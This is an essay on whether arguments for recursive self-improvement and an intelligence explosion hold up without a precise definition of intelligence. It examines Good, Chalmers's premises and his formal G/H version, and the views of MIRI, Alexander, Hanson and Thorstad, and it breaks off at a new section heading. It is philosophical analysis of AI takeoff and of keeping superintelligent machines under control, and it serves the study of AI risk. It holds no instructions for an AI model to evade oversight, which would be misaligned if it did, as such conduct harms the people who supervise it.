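# Reasoning about self-improving AI without a rigorous definition of intelligence

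## The argument for self-improving machines and the dispute over its key word

A self-improving machine changes itself or builds a successor so that it does a specified task better. The improvement is recursive if it also increases the ability to make further improvements. Some writers expect recursive self-improvement to lead quickly to intelligence far above the human level, an outcome they call an intelligence explosion. The idea dates from the first decades of computing and is now part of debates about how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) could become and how far governments should restrict it. Almost every statement of the idea relies on the word "intelligence", for which psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed about seventy definitions without agreeing on one.

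People disagree about how much the lack of a rigorous definition of intelligence matters. Some hold that a rough understanding of the word is enough to show that self-improving AI is plausible. Others answer that nobody can check a claim whose central term has no exact meaning.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, wrote the version of the argument that later writers quote. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design machines better than itself. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that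 people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Shorter quotations omit this condition, but the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge kept it in *Technological Singularity*.

The definition is rough, with no list of intellectual activities, no way to score them and no figure for how far a machine must surpass people. This does little harm for Good's purpose, because a machine that beat every living person at mathematics, engineering, persuasion and everything else that people do with their minds would qualify on any list. The definition covers all intellectual activities, including machine design, so Good never had to show that a machine that is clever in other ways would be a good designer. His argument therefore does not apply to a machine that outdoes people at most things but falls short of them at machine design.

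The word "unquestionably" hides a different gap in the argument. Suppose that people design the first ultraintelligent machine. Because it is a better designer than they are, it can design something better than the best machine they can design, and therefore something better than itself. This step is valid, but an explosion requires the same to be true of the second machine, the third and so on, with gains that do not dwindle to nothing. Good asserts this without arguing for it. He was just as confident in a 1959 IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, where he wrote that an explosion "will clearly occur" once a good enough machine goes to work on designing a better one.

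A passage from a few years later suggests where the confidence may have come from. Good (1962) placed a small lizard, a human baby and a "baby Newton" on a single scale of intelligence, and supposed that the step from the baby to the baby Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost. An explosion does look obvious if intelligence is a single scale with steps that small, but whether it is one is part of the dispute.

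Good's 1965 paper was mainly about a theory of how groups of brain cells represent meaning. He wrote of the machines that ultraintelligent machines would design, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but that does not refute his argument about what would happen after one was built.

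### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a stricter form. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished three levels. "AI" in his usage is artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human being. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

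1. There will be AI, before long (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Each line of the argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. Chalmers deliberately defined defeaters narrowly, because the conclusion would be nearly empty if they included anything that prevents superintelligence. His time scales are loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" within decades.

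He supported the equivalence premise by arguing that the brain is a machine which people will eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight. The extension premise depends on how people create AI. Programmers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, so creating AI by either method should soon lead to AI+. Other methods do not extend in this way. Sexual reproduction creates human intelligence, but better sex does not produce more intelligent babies, and past a certain point a more faithful emulation of a brain is no more intelligent than a less faithful one.

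The amplification premise spells out Good's reasoning step by step. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ system, AI₀ its creator, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. If each system AIₙ creates a successor AIₙ₊₁ that is more intelligent by at least δ, the sequence will eventually produce AI++. This depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems.

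A parody shows how much the argument depends on that step. During a discussion at Berkeley, a teacher remarked that what holds for designing machines may also hold for teaching people, and Chalmers developed the remark into an argument in *The Singularity: A Reply*. It defines a superteacher as someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher at every teaching activity. Teaching teachers is one such activity, so a superteacher could teach still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would unquestionably follow. The wording matches Good's almost phrase for phrase, yet hardly anyone would believe the conclusion. Pupils' brains have limited capacity, and a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. If machine design is different, it is because of facts about machines that Good's wording does not include.

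Chalmers laid the argument out in premises so that people who reject the conclusion could see "just what opponents need to deny" and consider what they would give up by denying it. He later called the attempt partially successful. Of the 26 commentaries that the article drew, he counted seven as wholeheartedly sceptical, and only three of those engaged with the premises in detail. In one of the three, the computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller gains reaches a limit, so the machines might never arrive at AI++. Chalmers answered that the definitions fix a minimum gain of δ for every generation. The inference therefore stands, and the objection has to be directed at the premise that each system will in fact produce a successor that much better. McDermott may still be right to doubt that premise.

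The conclusion follows from the three premises as long as "intelligence" means the same thing throughout, but whether the premises are true may depend on which meaning is used. Chalmers acknowledged that the argument assumes intelligence exists and can be compared between systems, since otherwise the notions of AI+ and AI++ make no sense. For simplicity, he assumed a measure that assigns an intelligence value to any system, then offered a second version of the argument that replaces intelligence with some more specific ability.

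### Four claims and three kinds of possibility

"Intelligence explosion" packs together four claims, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the next.

The weakest claim is that self-improvement can happen at all. It is satisfied by a translation program that adjusts its own settings and then makes fewer errors. Chalmers's extension premise requires much the same kind of improvement, since a small, finite amount of room for improvement is enough to get from AI to AI+.

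The claim that self-improvement can be recursive goes further. The translation program may be no better at adjusting its settings than it was before, in which case its next improvement will be no easier than the last. Recursion requires the system to get better at making improvements, which is why Good needed machine design on his list of activities. Chalmers noted that the process could start with a system far below the human level, provided that it could design better systems and they could do the same.

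A third claim is that the process would be fast, without which an explosion would differ little from ordinary progress. Chalmers's derivation of AI++ leaves out the words "soon after", and to restore them he adds the premise that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than brains do. The economist Robin Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would produce arbitrarily large increases in intelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, or 90 points in 300 years, which would reach AI+ at best.

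The last claim is that the process would have no limit. Chalmers worked through a case in which each machine takes two years of its own working time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, without end. The first generation takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes half a year. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … equals 4, infinitely many generations pass within four years, and both speed and intelligence exceed every finite level. An intelligence explosion does not require unlimited growth. At a gain of 10% per generation, 49 generations produce a hundredfold increase, and the process could stop there. So even if growth must end somewhere, it could end far above the human level.

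The word "can" in such claims has three possible meanings. A process is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. It is physically possible if the laws of nature allow it. It is practically possible if someone could achieve it with resources and methods they could actually have. The endless series above is logically possible, but Chalmers says that, under the currently accepted laws of physics, nobody should expect it to continue indefinitely. Practical possibility is harder to establish. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has designed a self-improving program on paper, called a Gödel machine, and claimed that it was well on the way to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers replied that implementation lagged far behind the theory, and asked for evidence that a version able to set off an explosion would be practically possible within a century.

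### Working definitions, formal definitions and measures

Several AI researchers have declined to say when human-level AI will arrive because they find the term ill-defined. Pat Hayes, a past president of the main American association for AI research, answered that he did not consider the notion meaningful. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, responds to these researchers in its essay *What is Intelligence?* with the example of the self-driving car.

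A working definition is a rough description that sorts clear cases but may leave borderline ones unsettled. "A car that finds its way through traffic without a driver" is a working definition. It excludes an ordinary family car, but doesn't settle whether to include a car that follows a buried cable, or the modified 1955 Studebaker that braked for obstacles by itself but could take only turns programmed in advance. An operational measure is a stated procedure that yields a number, such as the share of a journey that the car completes without human help. For the Navlab car that crossed the United States in 1995, that share was 98.2%. A formal definition states the idea in mathematical terms from which one can derive theorems. For a car, it might specify a set of road layouts and a set of ways in which other traffic may move, and count a control program as self-driving if it brings the car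 to its destination without a collision in every combination of the two. One could then try to prove that a given program qualifies, or that no program can.

MIRI concludes that the lack of a precise definition hardly held the engineers back, and that waiting for one before discussing the subject would have been a mistake. This is fair, but a footnote to the essay adds that the engineers used many precise measures, such as accident rates and how often the car got stuck.

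The same distinctions apply to intelligence. An IQ score is an operational measure. MIRI prefers to define intelligence as the power to achieve goals across many kinds of environment, divided by the resources used. Although this looks like a formula, MIRI calls it an imprecise working definition. Making it formal would require specifying which goals and environments count, how to weight them, and how to add up the resources.

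### The two sides

Some writers think a rough notion of intelligence is enough. They hold that vagueness about borderline cases cannot defeat the argument, because it concerns machines far beyond them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, point out that over thirty years humans won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees won none. They use "intelligence" as a label for whatever in human brains accounts for this. It has effects even if nobody can define it, just as a forest fire burns people who don't understand its chemistry. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), holds that the argument needs intelligence to exist only in the fuzzy way that all concepts exist.

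Critics object that a forecast of rapid growth is a claim about a quantity, and that no observation can contradict the forecast if nobody has said what the quantity is. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay on the website of the investment firm Pebblebed, argues that no concept in mathematics or computer science corresponds to intelligence in a way that would let anyone prove theorems about it, compute bounds on it or test for its presence. He concludes that worries about superintelligence are at best "not falsifiable enough to justify extreme measures". The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that any single score for general intelligence depends on arbitrary weights for different tasks, and that without one ordering from less to more, whatever grows exponentially cannot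 be intelligence. Some people who work on AI risk also want rigorous definitions. A safety textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, compares the field's need for them with the need of physics for metres and watts.

Some of this disagreement is only apparent. Alexander writes that his reasoning suggests an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, but he leaves open whether one will happen. Adams objects to drastic policies based on such reasoning. The forest fire comparison is weaker than it looks, because people have watched forests burn, whereas a runaway growth of machine intelligence is a prediction, and anyone deciding whether to believe it needs to know what they would see if it were false. Adams conflates the need for a formal definition, which theorems require, with the need for an operational measure, which is enough for a test. Much testable science does without theorems.

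A reader who has to judge a particular argument of this kind can put it through a series of checks, roughly in this order:

1. Which of the four claims does the argument support, and which kind of possibility does it have in view?
2. Does "intelligence" keep one meaning from the premises to the conclusion, and can a rough notion carry the argument that far?
3. What would a formal definition add, and does it match the ordinary notion?
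4. If the claim is about growth, is there a scale on which the growth has a size?
5. If someone offers a proof or a working example of self-improvement, what does it establish, and for which systems?
6. If someone offers an impossibility theorem, what does it rule out, and on what assumptions?
7. What observation would count against the claim?

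## How far a rough notion of intelligence can carry the argument

People reason successfully with undefined words every day. They can tell that a kettle is hotter than an ice cube without a theory of heat. Defenders of a rough notion of intelligence hold that "intelligence" is such a word, and that it needs to be no more precise in an argument about self-improving machines than in everyday speech.

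### Intelligence compared with strength

Scott Alexander, in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, compares intelligence to physical strength. Anyone can see that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother without defining strength. Alexander treats that statement as shorthand for many narrower claims, such as that Tyson would lift heavier weights, win at boxing and wrestling, and have a firmer grip. One could split each of these into claims about particular tests on particular days, but few people bother, because the claims correlate so closely that nearly all of them will turn out true or nearly all false. "Einstein is more intelligent than a toddler" is likewise shorthand for claims about arithmetic, riddles, reading and so on.

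This account also implies when such a word fails. If Tyson boxes better and Arnold Schwarzenegger lifts more, the question of who is stronger may have no answer, because strength is not a single ability. And if arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength, and neither helped in a fight, "strength" would be a useless concept. Its usefulness depends on how closely such abilities are correlated, which people can measure.

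Alexander concludes that intelligence is a useful concept in the same way that strength is. He compares two correlations, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, correlate at 0.72, and grip strength in a person's dominant hand correlates with grip strength in the other hand at 0.76.

The comparison is more favourable to intelligence than it looks, because the two correlations are almost equal even though reading and algebra are much less alike than squeezing with the left hand and squeezing with the right. Still, the square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two scores have in common. For the SAT this is about 52%, so nearly half of the variation in one score is unexplained by the other. Alexander accepts that this leaves room for surprises. The former chess champion Garry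 Kasparov scored 135 on an IQ test, which is modest for the best player in the world but impressive for someone exceptional only at chess.

The argument for an intelligence explosion needs little more than this. Alexander imagines a box of steroids with a lid so tight that only a very strong person can open it. Anyone who opens it will become even stronger, which he calls a "strength explosion". He admits that the example is dull but sees that as an advantage, because people tend to become mystical about the subject. Humans did something similar when they became clever enough to invent writing, which let them pass on what they had learned, and again when they added iodine to their diet, which raised average IQ by a few points. A machine that designs chips better than people do would be another case, since better chips allow larger machines.

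But the box holds only one dose. In the terms used earlier, this is self-improvement without recursion, because the extra strength does nothing to produce more steroids. Anything like Good's explosion would require a row of boxes, each with a tighter lid than the last, and each dose would have to add enough strength to open the next box. Chip design may be like this. Finding out would require studying chips and the people or machines that design them, and a better understanding of the word "intelligence" would not help much.

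Alexander also complains about isolated demands for rigour, meaning strict standards that people apply to one claim but not to similar claims elsewhere. People who readily call Einstein cleverer than a toddler turn philosophical when the subject lies in the distant future. He advises them to think of superintelligent machines as differing from present ones only in being very, very big. This is a fair answer to anyone who refuses to discuss the subject until somebody defines intelligence, but a weaker one to a critic who asks for more precision because the claim is more ambitious. Someone can say that Tyson is stronger than a grandmother without supplying a unit of measurement, but the claim that his strength will double every month needs one, as a similar claim would in any other field.

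Alexander claims only that the idea of an intelligence explosion is coherent. For reasons to expect one, he refers readers to Davidson's work on how fast AI might take off. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) go further in *Intelligence Explosion*, arguing that if people create human-level AI, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow. The comparison with strength helps make sense of this claim, but it gives no reason to put the chance at 50% rather than 1%.

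### Terms that became precise late

Luke Muehlhauser's MIRI essay, which compares intelligence with the self-driving car, also gives some older examples. He agrees with Bertrand Russell that one cannot start with precision and has to achieve it along the way. One example, from the physicist Milan Ćirković, is the concept of number, which mathematicians properly defined in the modern sense only in the twentieth century, after the development of axiomatic set theory. Another is the square root of −1. Mathematicians began to use it because it shortened their work and led to correct results, but took about two hundred years to find out what it meant.

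These mathematicians lacked a definition, but they had exact rules. Anyone who replaced the square of √−1 with −1 got the same answer as everyone else, and could often check it by another method. People who counted sheep before set theory also had exact rules without a definition. The examples therefore support using an undefined term when its users share a procedure for settling disputes. For intelligence, the closest equivalent is a test or some other measure of performance. Muehlhauser concedes in a footnote that AI researchers have many precise measures like this, but find it difficult to know how much a gain on any of them contributes to the final goal of general intelligence.

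He also limits his own argument by accepting that a term is useless if it carries no information. His working definition of intelligence, the power to achieve goals relative to the resources used, does carry some. It concerns performance that observers can measure from outside, so a machine does not count as intelligent merely because it is conscious or complicated. It also allows comparisons between very different things. MIRI approvingly quotes the wish for a definition that covers everything from an insect to an Einstein, and from a thermostat to the most sophisticated computer anyone could build.

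Muehlhauser writes that we usually care whether an AI performs well enough to replace human workers or to improve its own abilities without human help. One measure might not cover both abilities, since a machine could replace most office workers and still be unable to improve itself. Only the ability to improve itself bears directly on an intelligence explosion.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a newer defence of the rough notion, uses "intelligence" in two slightly different ways. It first uses the word for whatever it is about human brains that sets people apart from chimpanzees. A few paragraphs later, it says that the book uses the word for the capabilities themselves, not the processes that produce them. The difference hardly matters for warning people about dangerous machines, because an AI that did world-class research thousands of times faster than the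 best scientists would have enormous effects whatever we called it. It matters more for self-improvement, because a machine can raise a capability only by changing whatever produces it. We can't tell from a label for the capability whether it has one underlying cause or several hundred.

### "Betterness" and "tech"

The economist Robin Hanson turned this last point into a parody in 2011. Suppose somebody discovers the beginnings of a grand theory of "betterness" and uses it to make herself healthier, richer, better organised and harder working. She also becomes better at improving the theory, and after a few rounds she is so much better at everything that she can own, rule or conquer the world. Hardly anyone worries about this, Hanson wrote, because there is little reason to think there is a useful theory of betterness to find. In his view, people who predict an intelligence explosion use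 "intelligence" to mean much the same as mental betterness. Making something broadly more intelligent then means improving a great many useful capabilities, for which there is usually no quick method.

Hanson thought it was hard to give a mind an advantage that improves many abilities at once, but he allowed that removing a shared handicap is easy. For example, many abilities can improve at once when somebody stops taking a drug that has dulled their mind.

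The obvious reply to the comparison with betterness is that intelligent behaviour may well have shared mechanisms, and improving those would improve performance on many tasks together. Nobody thinks a single mechanism makes for a better cup of tea, a better car and a better planet, so a general theory of betterness would have nothing to describe. A large part of being good at things is the ability to infer general patterns from examples. This ability is not unique to humans, and there is a mathematical theory of it, though not one that provides a practical method.

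Alexander gives the best evidence for this reply. He recalls that in the 2000s and 2010s, sophisticated AI researchers made fun of the idea that one could create general intelligence and then apply it to everything. They compared it to thinking that a car is made of horsepower and needs no pistons or spark plugs. They expected progress to come from linguists working on language and neuroscientists working on vision. OpenAI instead trained very large general-purpose networks on huge amounts of data, and the networks became good at language with, as far as Alexander knows, no help from linguistics. The computer scientist Richard Sutton uses the term "the bitter lesson" for this pattern, in which giving a general system more computing power and data works better than clever attempts to build understanding into a system.

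If the bitter lesson is right, Hanson was wrong to doubt that anything raises many mental abilities at once, because computing power and data do so. But the lesson lends much less support to the scenario he was mocking, in which one machine makes a discovery about intelligence and surpasses the rest of the world within days or weeks. Computing power and data cost money, take time to acquire, and are available to competitors. When progress comes from accumulating such resources, a single insight is less likely to put one machine far ahead. Hanson still doubted a sudden explosion twelve years later, when GPT-4 was about to appear. In the podcast episode *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023), he argued that the history of the world justifies starting with a very low probability. He said that firms are already superintelligences of a sort, and they improve only slowly.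 Like the "teaching explosion", this comparison is weakened by a difference between people and programs. A firm cannot redesign the brains of its staff, whereas a program might redesign itself, so the slowness of firms is only moderate evidence about programs.

The blogger Alexander Kruel complained instead that the word "intelligence" explains too little. He argued this in an essay called "The Futility of Intelligence" and defended it in *Reply to Yvain on ‘The Futility of Intelligence’* (Yvain was Scott Alexander's pen name at the time). Kruel borrowed an account of how the writers of *Star Trek* produced technical dialogue. The crew try to "tech the tech" and fail, and then the android Data mentions a theory that they might tech the other tech. The scene sounds like people solving a problem, but the words have no content. Kruel thought "intelligence" is just as misleading when people use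 it to evaluate the risks of AI. He granted that the word has some explanatory power, as "technology" and "emergence" do. It may be true that morality is an emergent property of physical systems, but knowing this does not help anyone decide whether an act is moral or predict which physical systems will have moral properties.

Kruel's complaint fits some sentences better than others. "The machine uses its intelligence to make itself more intelligent" comes close to "tech the tech", because it leaves out what the machine would actually do and what might stop it. "Einstein is more intelligent than a toddler" is informative, since anyone who believes it can predict who will do better on a riddle that neither has seen. By Muehlhauser's own standard, then, the word is useful when it lets us predict performance on new tasks, which it does only to the extent that abilities are correlated.

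### Whether abilities rise together in machines

Cognitive abilities correlate to a fair degree in humans. Psychologists call the common element *g*, for general intelligence, though Chalmers notes that the statistician Cosma Shalizi has argued that *g* is a statistical artefact. Chalmers adds that a measure that correlates with certain abilities in humans need not correlate with them in artificial systems.

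There are good reasons for this caution. Alexander explains the human correlations partly by schooling, nutrition, exposure to lead and the effects of age on the brain, all of which act on many abilities at once. Nutrition and ageing do not affect software. He explains the differences between species mainly by the number of neurons and partly by the length of childhood, which has a closer parallel in machines because networks vary in size and in the amount of training. Even among animals, he makes an exception for specialised instincts, such as those that let birds navigate very well without being clever in other ways.

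Many machines resemble the birds. A chess program can beat every human and still be unable to add up a shopping bill. Across all the machines built so far, skill at one mental task is a poor predictor of skill at others. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are the main counterexample. Alexander points out that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, did better than GPT-2 and GPT-3 on both the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT. He sees this as an instance of a general principle that people, animals or artefacts that do better on one part also do better on the other.

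Three models from a single company are not much evidence for a general principle, and such a comparison can also hide trade-offs between abilities within a generation. In a hypothetical example, three generations of models average 20, 50 and 80 out of 100 in both mathematics and language. In each generation, one model scores five points above average in mathematics and five below in language, one is average in both, and one is five below in mathematics and five above in language. The correlation between the two scores is about 0.95 across all nine models, which looks like strong evidence of a common ability, but it is −1 within any one generation, because models that score higher in mathematics score lower in language by the same amount.

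Both numbers are correct, but they apply to different questions. The 0.95 is relevant for comparing a new model with an old one. The arbitrary weights that Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to do not affect the order of the generations, because every model in a later generation beats every model in an earlier one at both tasks. Within a generation, the ranking depends entirely on the weights, and asking which model is most intelligent is like asking about Tyson and Schwarzenegger. A rough notion of intelligence is therefore adequate for a machine that surpasses people at everything, but not for one that surpasses them at some things and falls short at others.

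Self-improvement depends on what happens when a system changes, which the correlation of 0.95 cannot show because it only describes how existing models differ. If one of the nine models modifies itself to score higher in mathematics, its language will improve if the modification resembles the step from one generation to the next, but get worse if it resembles the differences within a generation. Similarly, steroids strengthen every muscle and squeezing a rubber ball strengthens one hand, and both are compatible with a correlation of 0.76 between the strength of the two hands. To find out what a modification does, somebody would have to change one thing in a system and then test the abilities that the change was not meant to improve, including the ability to design AI.

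Chalmers calls the extent of such correlations a substantive open question. He makes it somewhat easier by pointing out that they need to hold only within some type of system that can go on creating others of the same type, not in every machine people might create. On this view, chess programs are no objection as long as some other kind of program has abilities that rise together. A defender of the argument still has to say which kind, and show that the correlations continue at levels no existing system has reached.

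### Replacing the word with one reading at a time

A reader can test whether an argument depends on a change in the meaning of "intelligence" without first deciding what intelligence is. The reader writes out the argument, lists the plausible meanings of the word, and substitutes one of them everywhere it appears. The reader then checks whether each premise is still believable and the conclusion still interesting, and repeats this for each meaning. The argument passes if at least one meaning satisfies both conditions. If every premise is believable under some meaning, but no single meaning makes them all believable, the argument relies on equivocation.

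Good's argument can be written in this form:

1. People will build a machine that is more intelligent than any human being.
2. Such a machine will be better than any human being at designing intelligent machines.
3. A machine that is better at designing intelligent machines will build one more intelligent than itself, and so will each of its successors, without the gains dwindling to nothing.
4. Therefore, there will be machines far more intelligent than any human being.

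CeSIA observes that the word "intelligence" describes several overlapping abilities, and that psychologists stress measurable cognitive skills while computer scientists look at performance on tasks. A critic of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) found three meanings in it: the ability to perform most or all of the mental tasks that people perform, a quantity measurable along a single dimension, and skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. Skill at designing machines is a fourth possible meaning, since Good's argument relies on it so heavily. The table shows how each meaning affects the argument.

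| "Intelligence" means | Is the machine a better designer than people? (premise 2) | Does each machine build a better one? (premise 3) | What the conclusion then says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability at every mental task that people perform | Yes, because design is one of the tasks | Uncertain, because many separate abilities have to improve | Machines will far surpass people at everything |
| A single score, such as IQ | Uncertain, because a high scorer may be a poor designer | Simple to state, but true only if design ability rises with the score | Machines will have enormous scores |
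| Skill at prediction and planning | In part, because design also takes specialised skills | Unclear | Machines will be superb planners, perhaps with little else |
| Ability to design machines that are good designers | Yes, because this is what the word now means | This is the whole question | Machines will be superb designers, perhaps with little else |

On the first reading, which is Good's own, premise 2 is true by definition, but premise 3 is very demanding. The machine has to build a successor that is better at mathematics, persuasion, engineering and everything else, and there may be no single thing it could increase to achieve this.

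The second reading, which treats intelligence as a single quantity, has the opposite strengths. One can write down and solve an equation in which that quantity grows at a rate that depends on its present size. But one can easily imagine a machine that reasons abstractly and passes IQ tests, yet is useless at building better AI. Bostrom's critic concludes that the argument for an explosion seems plausible because it switches between the two readings. It uses the first, in which intelligence covers every mental task, to show that the machine would be good at designing AI, and the second to show that gains in intelligence would lead to further gains.

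Defenders can answer that nothing prevents a machine from improving several abilities at once. This is mathematically possible, since several quantities that increase one another can grow together just as a single quantity can grow. Chalmers allows for such a case, in which high values of two capacities jointly lead to higher values of both. But defenders must then show that every ability the process requires keeps up, because one that lags behind may hold back the rest.

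The word "intelligence" can also change meaning after the supposed explosion. Bostrom's critic gives the example of what the machine could do next. If intelligence means being better than people at every mental task, the machine is by definition better at strategy, persuasion and computer hacking. If it means skill at prediction and planning, these are extra abilities that the machine may or may not acquire. An author who uses the second meaning to argue for rapid growth and the first to assume these abilities has left out the step of showing that the machine would acquire them.

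A conclusion that fails the check may still be true, but the argument for it is missing a premise, usually that two of the readings go together. In Good's argument, the missing premise might be that machines with higher general scores are also better at designing machines. This could well be true, and would repair the argument, but it is a claim about correlations, so it needs evidence of the kind discussed above and can't be derived from the meaning of a word. The check also covers only the four readings listed, so an argument that fails on all of them may still work on a fifth.

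### The Turing example

To support the proportionality thesis, which ties gains in design ability to gains in intelligence, Chalmers writes that even among humans, relatively small differences in design capacity seem to lead to large differences in the systems people design. His example is Alan Turing, who was not so very different from an average person, yet whose work led to the computer, while the average person's work leads to nothing of importance. If a small advantage in the designer produces such a large one in the product, gains should grow from one generation to the next.

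The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that the example is about design ability, while the thesis is about intelligence. Thorstad writes that we would not want to deny that many people of Turing's time were more intelligent than Turing was but much less capable of designing intelligent systems. If design ability rose in proportion to intelligence, these people should have been better than Turing at designing such systems.

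Thorstad then uses "design ability" throughout the example and finds two problems. For self-improvement to continue, the machines Turing designed would themselves have to be able designers, and it is not obvious that they could design anything at all. Nor is it obvious that the difference between Turing and an average person was small. It is natural to judge designers by what they design, and by that measure Turing was far more able than an average contemporary. A large difference in the designer then leads to a large difference in the product, so the example no longer suggests that gains grow.

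There is a third quantity in the example, besides intelligence and design ability. Chalmers compares "a computer" with "nothing of importance", which ranks the products by their importance. A printing press is also important, but it is no better than a wooden block at designing printing presses. The example does make one thing plausible, which is that the value of an invention can depend very steeply on the ability of the inventor. A self-improving process needs the inventions to be inventors, and the example does not bear on that. (Thorstad has a separate objection, that one success early in the history of computing says little about whether growth would last, which belongs with the question of growth.)

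### Chalmers's repair: an explosion without the word

Chalmers anticipated much of this trouble. His section "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence" replaces the disputed term "intelligence" with two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have G. H is some capacity that people care about, such as the ability to do science or to make weapons, and it has to rise when G rises far enough. In the original argument, intelligence served as both G and H. Chalmers suggests that G might be programming ability and H some specific ability to reason.

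He also gives an exact version. Let G(x) be the amount of the capacity that system x has, expressed as a positive number. Let G′(x) be the highest value of G that x could give to a system of its own making. G is self-amplifying, starting from human beings, if two conditions hold:

- G′ is greater than G for human beings, so that we can create a system that surpasses us.
- Among the systems that descend from us through ever higher values of G, whenever a surpasses b, G′(a)/G′(b) is at least as large as G(a)/G(b).

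The second condition is the proportionality thesis with the word "intelligence" removed. A system that is 10% better than another at G must be able to build something at least 10% better than the best the other could build.

The explosion now follows. Call human beings AI₀ and the first system that surpasses them AI₁, and let δ be the ratio of their scores, G(AI₁)/G(AI₀). (In the earlier version of the argument, δ was a difference.) By the second condition, the best system AI₁ can build scores at least δ times as high as the best AI₀ can build. AI₀ built AI₁, so the best system AI₀ can build scores at least G(AI₁). Therefore AI₁ can build a system AI₂ that scores at least δ times as high as AI₁. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and to every later system.

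Suppose that humans score 100 and build a system that scores 110, so that δ is 1.1. That system can build one that scores at least 121, the next can reach at least 133, and so on. Each score is at least 1.1 times the one before, so the scores eventually pass any given level, as long as nothing prevents the systems from using their abilities.

For H, Chalmers requires only that for every level of H, some level of G is high enough to guarantee it. H may therefore rise much more slowly than G. If a hundredfold increase in H takes a thousandfold increase in G, and G grows 10% per generation, the process needs 73 generations, compared with 49 for a hundredfold increase in G alone. The conditions also need to hold only for as many generations as the conclusion requires.

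The link from G to H can be even more indirect. Chalmers remarks that it is not especially plausible that a better designer of machines is happier, but somewhat more plausible that it is better at creating happy systems. So even if G does not bring H, it may bring the ability to create systems with H, whether H is happiness or scientific talent. H will then increase only if the designers choose to create such systems.

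This version passes the substitution check, since the ambiguous word no longer appears in it. It also does not depend on whether there is a single thing called intelligence, whether *g* is an artefact, or whether a human being can be compared with a machine in general. Someone who believes that "intelligence" is a meaningless word can accept every step. This version also answers part of Hanson's objection, because it requires only one capacity that can be used to increase itself and a connection from that capacity to something important, rather than a theory of everything that minds do.

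The drawback is that the argument can no longer rely on a premise that is true by definition, as Good's did. Someone has to name the capacity G and show that it has the required properties. Chalmers claims only plausibility for programming ability, saying it is "not unreasonable" to think that we can create systems with more of it than we have, and that these systems could do the same in turn. Thorstad, however, thinks that those who claim enormous increases in intelligence should specify which notion they mean and explain why such increases would lead to proportional increases in the ability to design intelligent agents. Replacing "intelligence" with "programming ability" at least partly meets the first demand but does not address the second.

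Programming ability may not be the right candidate for G. People who create AI systems also collect data, run experiments and design chips, and a machine that wrote excellent code might still depend on them for that work. In that case, its programming ability could double without doubling its ability to create better programmers. One could widen G to include everything that goes into creating AI, but that would make it harder to measure and closer to the original rough notion.

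Showing that a capacity amplifies itself takes more than one successful step. If human beings with a score of 100 build a system that scores 110, they have met the first condition but provided no evidence about the second. The next generation is more informative. If the best system that the new one can build scores 121 or more, the gains are holding up, assuming that 110 was the best people could do. If its best scores 115, it has still improved on itself, but G has failed the condition on which the explosion depends. In practice, an observer sees only what a system did build, which may not be the best it could have built, so a disappointing successor does not settle the matter unless somebody has made sure that the system used its full ability.

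## Formal definitions of intelligence and what they settle

Chalmers's exact version of the argument gives every system a number, G(x), but he does not explain how to obtain it. Several researchers have proposed formal definitions that would yield such a number, or at least a yes-or-no answer. Such a definition makes it possible to prove theorems about the defined quantity, but someone still has to argue that this quantity is what the original claim was about.

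### Replacing a vague concept with an exact one

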